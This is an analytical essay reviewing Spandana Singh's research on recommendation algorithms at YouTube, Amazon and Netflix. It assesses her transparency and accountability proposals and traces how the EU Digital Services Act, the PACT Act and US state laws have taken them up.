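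The most serious accusation was that YouTube gradually led people towards extremism. Recommendations accounted for over 70% of viewing time, so even a small bias could have affected many people. Singh cites research from Data & Society, which found that YouTube's system grouped channels linked to Fox News and the Republican Party with those of conspiracy theorists. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube employee, argued that the company profited from divisive videos. Mozilla collected stories from users who had ended up among harmful videos they hadn't looked for.

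None of this shows that recommendations changed many people's beliefs. Links between channels don't show who followed them, and Mozilla's stories came from people who had something to report. The political scientists Kevin Munger and Joseph Phillips argued that earlier studies hadn't found a noticeable effect of the algorithm on radicalisation, and that the supply of extreme videos and the demand for them mattered more. Becca Lewis of Data & Society pointed to search and to the relationships between creators and their audiences. YouTube said its own tests showed people who watched an extreme video then got more moderate recommendations on average. But a minority could still have got more extreme ones, and YouTube didn't publish the data. Singh presents both sides, and is right that outsiders couldn't settle the question without better access.

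Amazon's recommendations had a different weakness, which came from collaborative filtering. The system matched items that the same customers tended to buy or rate, so it could make suggestions quickly from a huge catalogue without needing information about what the products were for. In 2017, Britain's Channel 4 News found that when users searched for a common chemical used in food, Amazon suggested the other ingredients of black powder, an explosive. Buyers could also manipulate the rankings. Supporters of the QAnon conspiracy theory coordinated purchases and five-star reviews of a book, which reached Amazon's top 75 bestselling books in March 2019.

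Netflix sold subscriptions, not ads, but it still needed to hold people's attention because the average user lost interest after 60 to 90 seconds of browsing. Recommendations drove about 80% of the hours people streamed. Netflix personalised the rows on its home page, the titles in each row and the order of those titles. From 2017, it also personalised each title's thumbnail.

Some Black users then noticed thumbnails that gave Black actors misleading prominence. One saw *Love Actually* advertised with Keira Knightley and Chiwetel Ejiofor, who has a minor role, while other people saw the film's main stars. Netflix replied that it didn't ask for members' race, gender or ethnicity, and said, "The only information we use is a member's viewing history."

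This may well be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint. If people who watched many films with Black leads were more likely to click on pictures of Black actors, software could learn the pattern without any data on race. Singh makes this point about inference and adds that Netflix should explain more about how it trained the system. But the evidence comes from users' reports, so it doesn't show how often Black users received such images or how their thumbnails differed overall from other people's.

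### Explanation and control

Singh concludes that Netflix explained its system better than YouTube and Amazon did but gave users fewer controls. Her case studies suggest that the comparison is slightly more complicated.

| In early 2020 | Explaining the system | Explaining one recommendation | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix | Help page; executives' talks and articles | Little | Change ratings; remove titles from viewing history |
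| YouTube | Little | Some, mainly on the home page | Turn off autoplay; block channels; clear or pause history |
| Amazon | Short general page | Yes, for example a past rating | Exclude purchases; mark items as gifts or "not interested" |

Netflix explained how its recommendations worked in general better than Amazon did, but Amazon was better at telling customers why it had suggested a particular product. Singh says Netflix didn't explain individual suggestions at all, which is a little harsh, since its "Because You Watched" row gives at least a partial reason.

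Controls also help only the people who find them. Google's account page had 2.5 billion visits in 2018, but according to Singh only 20 million people a month opened the advertising settings. An explanation of how an algorithm works overall can help journalists and researchers even if most users never read it, but it has to be specific. Ranking Digital Rights' *Unaccountable Algorithms* assessed 14 platforms. Nine disclosed something about whether they used algorithms to curate, recommend or rank content, and all were vague about how they used them.

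Some companies have since explained more. MediaNama reported that Twitter published source code for its "For You" feed in 2023, and that a couple of months later Instagram described how it ranked posts. Source code alone doesn't fully explain the order of a feed, which also depends on what the models have learned and on the data the company holds about each user.

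## What did she ask of platforms and lawmakers, and how have the proposals fared?

Singh asked platforms to disclose much more about their algorithms and to give users more control over them. She asked lawmakers to require disclosure, protect personal data and apply civil rights law online. The European Union has since required much of this disclosure, especially from the largest platforms. By the start of 2025, Congress had passed none of the main bills she discussed.

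### Different information for different readers

In *Charting a Path Forward*, Singh recommends tiered transparency, in which a platform gives users, researchers and regulators different information. Users mostly need a plain explanation of how a system affects them and what they can change. Researchers and journalists need technical detail. Singh passes on a suggestion from Daphne Keller, a platform regulation specialist at Stanford University, that companies give both groups application programming interfaces (APIs). An API lets a researcher's program query the platform, for example to check whether an algorithm treats two kinds of user differently. Regulators need different information depending on the law they enforce.

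OTI had already worked out much of the detail for content moderation. It helped write the Santa Clara Principles (2018), minimum standards for platforms that remove posts or suspend accounts. In October 2018, Singh and Kevin Bankston published a toolkit that compared how 35 internet and telecommunications companies reported on takedowns. OTI's *Assessing YouTube, Facebook and Twitter's Content Takedown Policies* (2019) reviewed the three platforms under the headings of numbers, notice and appeals.

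By 2020 she wanted platforms to publish more detailed figures. In a statement on the PACT Act for the Open Technology Institute (2020), she and K.J. Bagchi asked platforms to report how many posts government units and other official flaggers had reported to them. They also asked for separate figures on removals and on milder steps, such as labelling a post or ranking it lower. Otherwise a company could report a million "actions" without showing whether it had deleted the posts or only made them harder to find.

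*Trained for Deception* contains the most detailed requests on advertising. In it, the Coalition to Fight Digital Deception asked for searchable public libraries of all ads, figures on the ads each company removed, and the number of rule-breaking ads it had approved by mistake. The paper lists organisations as its authors, so it is better evidence of OTI's position than of Singh's. Its case for including all ads is convincing because Facebook relied on advertisers to label their own ads as political, so an unlabelled ad could be left out of a library limited to political ads.

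Singh herself reported an objection to disclosure from the legal scholars Maayan Perel and Niva Elkin-Koren, who argue that opening an algorithm's "black box" may reveal little of use. Leerssen (2024), in *Outside the Black Box*, discusses similar doubts and turns to "observability", or letting outsiders watch what a platform does in practice. The objection is strongest against publishing source code and weaker against most of Singh's proposals, since removal figures, ad libraries and research APIs all concern what a system does.

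In September 2021, Facebook released its first public guidelines on the posts it demotes. Singh's New America post *Facebook Releases Information on Algorithmic Content Ranking, but More Transparency Is Needed* (2021) calls them the first comprehensive policies of their kind from any platform. But Facebook still hadn't explained the important part, which was how the feed ranked posts and whether demotion had reduced the spread of harmful ones.

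Companies also worry about disclosing too much. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, said the PACT Act would hand bad actors "a cheat sheet". Publishing exact detection rules does carry that risk, because spammers who know that a filter acts on the tenth identical message will send nine. But that risk is a poor reason to withhold the number of successful appeals. The same distinction applies to trade secrets, since a rival could copy a ranking formula but would gain little from an error rate.

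Singh did not say which goals the algorithms should put first. Some experts wanted platforms to give less weight to engagement and more to truthful content, while others prioritized racial fairness, diversity of opinion or competition. She accepted that one system could hardly serve all these goals and reported calls to decide which matter most. Even all the figures she asked for might not settle that disagreement.

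### Researchers, audits and personal data

Singh wanted companies to set up programmes to give vetted researchers data more sensitive than the public could see. Companies objected that wide access could help competitors and endanger privacy, as in the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data on millions of Facebook users through a quiz app. Vetting reduces the risk, but it has to cover more than credentials, since the app's developer was a Cambridge University academic. A weakness of Singh's version is that companies would choose the researchers themselves and could keep out their critics.

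Audits raise a harder privacy problem, because testing for racial bias requires knowing users' races, which many platforms didn't collect. Guesses based on postcodes or interests are unreliable, and the errors tend to hide discrimination. Suppose a job ad reaches 10% of white users and 5% of Black users. If the groups are the same size and the auditor mistakes a fifth of each for the other, the measured rates will be 9% and 6%, so a gap of five percentage points will look like three.

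In 2020 Singh didn't say whether companies should collect data on race to solve this. A year later she signed comments from the Open Technology Institute (OTI) to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. OTI opposed collecting the data because people had little trust in the companies and the US had no comprehensive privacy law to protect it. OTI also acknowledged that some civil rights groups wanted companies to collect it, and asked NIST when the benefits might outweigh the risk. This is a reasonable position on privacy, but it leaves auditors with workarounds such as the voter records in the Facebook ad experiment.

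OTI's comments to NIST draw on *Cracking Open the Black Box* (Singh and Doty, 2021), a broader report about high-risk AI in business and government. The report surveyed ways to make algorithms fairer and more accountable, and called for more attention to how these could work together. In the comments, OTI wanted developers to test high-risk systems both before and after release, because a system and its uses can change. It also said that people should be able to appeal decisions on matters such as credit, and that some systems might be too dangerous to use at all. OTI defined high-risk systems as those that pose "high risks" to people's rights and freedoms, which doesn't help much in deciding which systems these are.

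Auditors need an agreed method too. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* calls algorithmic audits ill-defined and argues that inadequate ones can hide problems. For example, an auditor who checked only whether advertisers could exclude women from a job ad would miss any skew in who the platform showed the ad to.

Singh wanted users to have a say in whether platforms collected their data, used it to shape their feeds and trained algorithms on it. She also recommended letting users move their data between services, but this probably helps less with a social network than with, say, a music library, because users can take their own posts with them but not their friends.

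### The Digital Services Act

Singh (2020) advised the EU in *Thinking Through Transparency and Accountability Commitments Under The Digital Services Act*, five months before the European Commission proposed the law. She wanted companies' reports to be standardised enough to compare, but flexible enough for each platform to report what mattered on its own service and develop better measures. She also warned that expensive duties could make it harder for small platforms to compete.

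The final Act covers much of her programme. Its strictest rules apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| What Singh asked for | What the DSA requires |
|---|---|
| Reports on moderation | At least one a year, with an exemption for small companies |
| Notice and appeals | Reasons for a restriction and a way to contest it |
| Explanation and control of recommendations | The main ranking criteria; from the largest platforms, also an option without profiling |
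| Data for vetted researchers | Access to the largest platforms' data for research on risks to society |
| Audits | A yearly independent audit of the largest platforms |

Many organisations asked for similar rules, so the overlap isn't evidence that Singh influenced the law. The Act also improves on her proposal for researchers in one way, because regulators do the vetting instead of the companies.

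The EU has since chosen more uniformity than she advised. Platforms must now use official templates, and the first reports in the new format cover the second half of 2025. The templates leave companies less room to invent better measures but make reports much easier to compare. Outsiders can also check a report's totals against the public database to which platforms send their individual moderation decisions. This check can reveal that at least one of the two records is wrong, but not whether the decisions were right.

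HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, explains that the Act's transparency rules should help authorities and researchers recognise risks such as disinformation early. Periodic totals are poorly suited to this, so the other duties matter more. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Statement on the Release of Digital Services Act Risk and Audit Reports* (2024), the first risk assessments and independent audits came out in November 2024. The initiative, which had also published Singh's post, called their release an important step.

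One of Singh's requests was for the DSA to expose how officials can get posts removed without making a formal legal request. Europol and several EU countries run internet referral units, which find posts and flag them to platforms, often citing the platform's own rules instead of the law. The Act does make platforms report official removal orders and notices from approved "trusted flaggers", but those figures concern illegal content. A referral that relies only on a company's rules can still be left out of them.

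Enforcement has begun to reach recommendation systems and research data. In June 2025 the Commission announced binding commitments from AliExpress, Alibaba's online marketplace, in six areas that included both. Chapman (2025), in *Lessons from AliExpress' Binding Commitments Under EU's Digital Services Act*, considers the commitments on recommendations important but would have liked more structured disclosure. In its first non-compliance decision under the Act (covered in Peers, 2026), the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly over its ad library and its obstacles to researchers.

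Access is still poor in practice. NetLab UFRJ, a research group at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, compared platforms in the EU, the UK and Brazil and found few reliable ways to obtain users' public posts. It rated only Bluesky's and YouTube's public APIs as meaningful, and X's charges limited the use of its API. Brazil, which has no dedicated transparency law, had the least access overall, which is consistent with the idea that regulation helps. But the DSA is unlikely to explain the two best APIs, since they worked equally well in all three places.

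### Free speech and the PACT Act

Singh had to be more careful in the US. In *Regulating Platform Algorithms*, a brief probably from late 2021, she explains that the First Amendment stops the government from requiring private platforms to keep or remove particular kinds of lawful content. The government can require platforms to disclose how they make their own choices, but in a note to *Charting a Path Forward* she warns that Congress must ask only about companies' existing practices, because compelled speech would also be unconstitutional.

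The PACT Act combined disclosure rules that Singh supported with changes to Section 230 that she did not. In a statement for the July 2020 Senate hearing, Singh and Bagchi praised the required reports on moderation and appeals, and called the bill "a significant improvement" on rival bills. But a platform could lose its legal protection if it failed to remove illegal content within 24 hours of receiving notice and a copy of a court order. They expected companies to respond by deleting too much, and saw the same danger in Germany's 24-hour rule.

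The bill didn't specify which court orders counted. Someone could win an order by default because an anonymous user never came to court, or a higher court could reverse an order after the platform had deleted the post. Suppose a platform sees only a 5% chance that a doubtful order is valid, but expects to lose $100,000 if it ignores a valid one. Leaving the post up has an expected cost of $5,000, far more than one post earns, so the platform will probably delete it.

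Stanford CIS (2020), an internet law centre, was more favourable to the court-order test. It noted that many human rights experts, legislatures and courts had settled on this standard after struggling with vaguer ones, but criticised the drafting, which would have made it too easy for Congress to drop the requirement later. The disagreement is fairly narrow, since a clear definition of a valid order would address many of Singh and Bagchi's complaints.

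Singh and Bagchi objected more fundamentally to the bill's provision on federal enforcement, which would have removed Section 230 protection whenever the federal government enforced a civil law against a platform. They feared that companies would delete posts to avoid such cases, and that platforms would be exposed to the "political whims" of agency heads. They also asked which laws had gone unenforced because of Section 230. In the statement they asked for amendments, but six weeks later Singh wrote more bluntly that OTI "opposes" the Section 230 changes.

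The bill's sponsors reintroduced it in March 2021. ITIF (2021), a technology policy think tank, agreed with its goals but thought it would overburden platforms. Of two other bills from that Congress, one would have required impact assessments of automated decisions, and the other would have given outside researchers a way to access platforms' data, according to the AI Now Institute. Keller (2022) told the Senate that the US "can and should follow suit" after the EU's Digital Services Act. None of these bills had become law by the start of 2025.

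Singh thought a comprehensive privacy law should come first, but Congress had not passed one either. Platforms need large amounts of personal data to train their algorithms and personalise feeds, so limits on data collection would affect every system in her series. She considered the state laws in California, Colorado and Virginia too weak, and credited the General Data Protection Regulation with giving the EU a base for more detailed rules on algorithms.

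California passed a reporting law, AB 587, which made social media companies describe how they handled hate speech, disinformation and other categories. The Anti-Defamation League's review, *AB587 Revisited*, found that most companies complied to some degree and that their reports became more standardised. Some figures were still hard to compare because the platforms had different features, as Singh had warned in her DSA post. X challenged the law, and in September 2024 a federal appeals court found that requiring reports on these categories probably violated the First Amendment. California agreed in February 2025 not to enforce that requirement.

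This weakens but doesn't refute Singh's case that disclosure is the legally safer option. A plain count of removed posts is probably easier to defend than a report on "disinformation", because the report requires companies to take a position on a disputed term. Where no law applies, companies decide what to publish. Access Now, a digital rights group, has tracked voluntary reports since 2014, and its *Transparency Reporting Index 2025* now covers content moderation as well as government requests for data.

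State lawmakers have also turned to the design of algorithms. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, New York and California passed laws in 2024 to restrict children's exposure to "addictive feeds", and 42 states joined a lawsuit against Meta over its design choices. These measures go beyond the disclosure that Singh emphasised in 2020 and raise harder free speech questions.

Her civil rights proposal has advanced without a new federal law. She wanted Congress to clarify that existing anti-discrimination laws, such as the Fair Housing Act, apply online. As she notes in *Regulating Platform Algorithms*, fair housing campaigners and the federal housing department had already used these laws against platforms. In June 2022 the Justice Department settled a Fair Housing Act case with Meta, which agreed to build a system to reduce the differences between the people eligible to see a housing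 ad and those who actually saw it. The system compares the two groups by sex and estimated race, so it relies on the same kind of guesswork that makes audits for racial bias unreliable.
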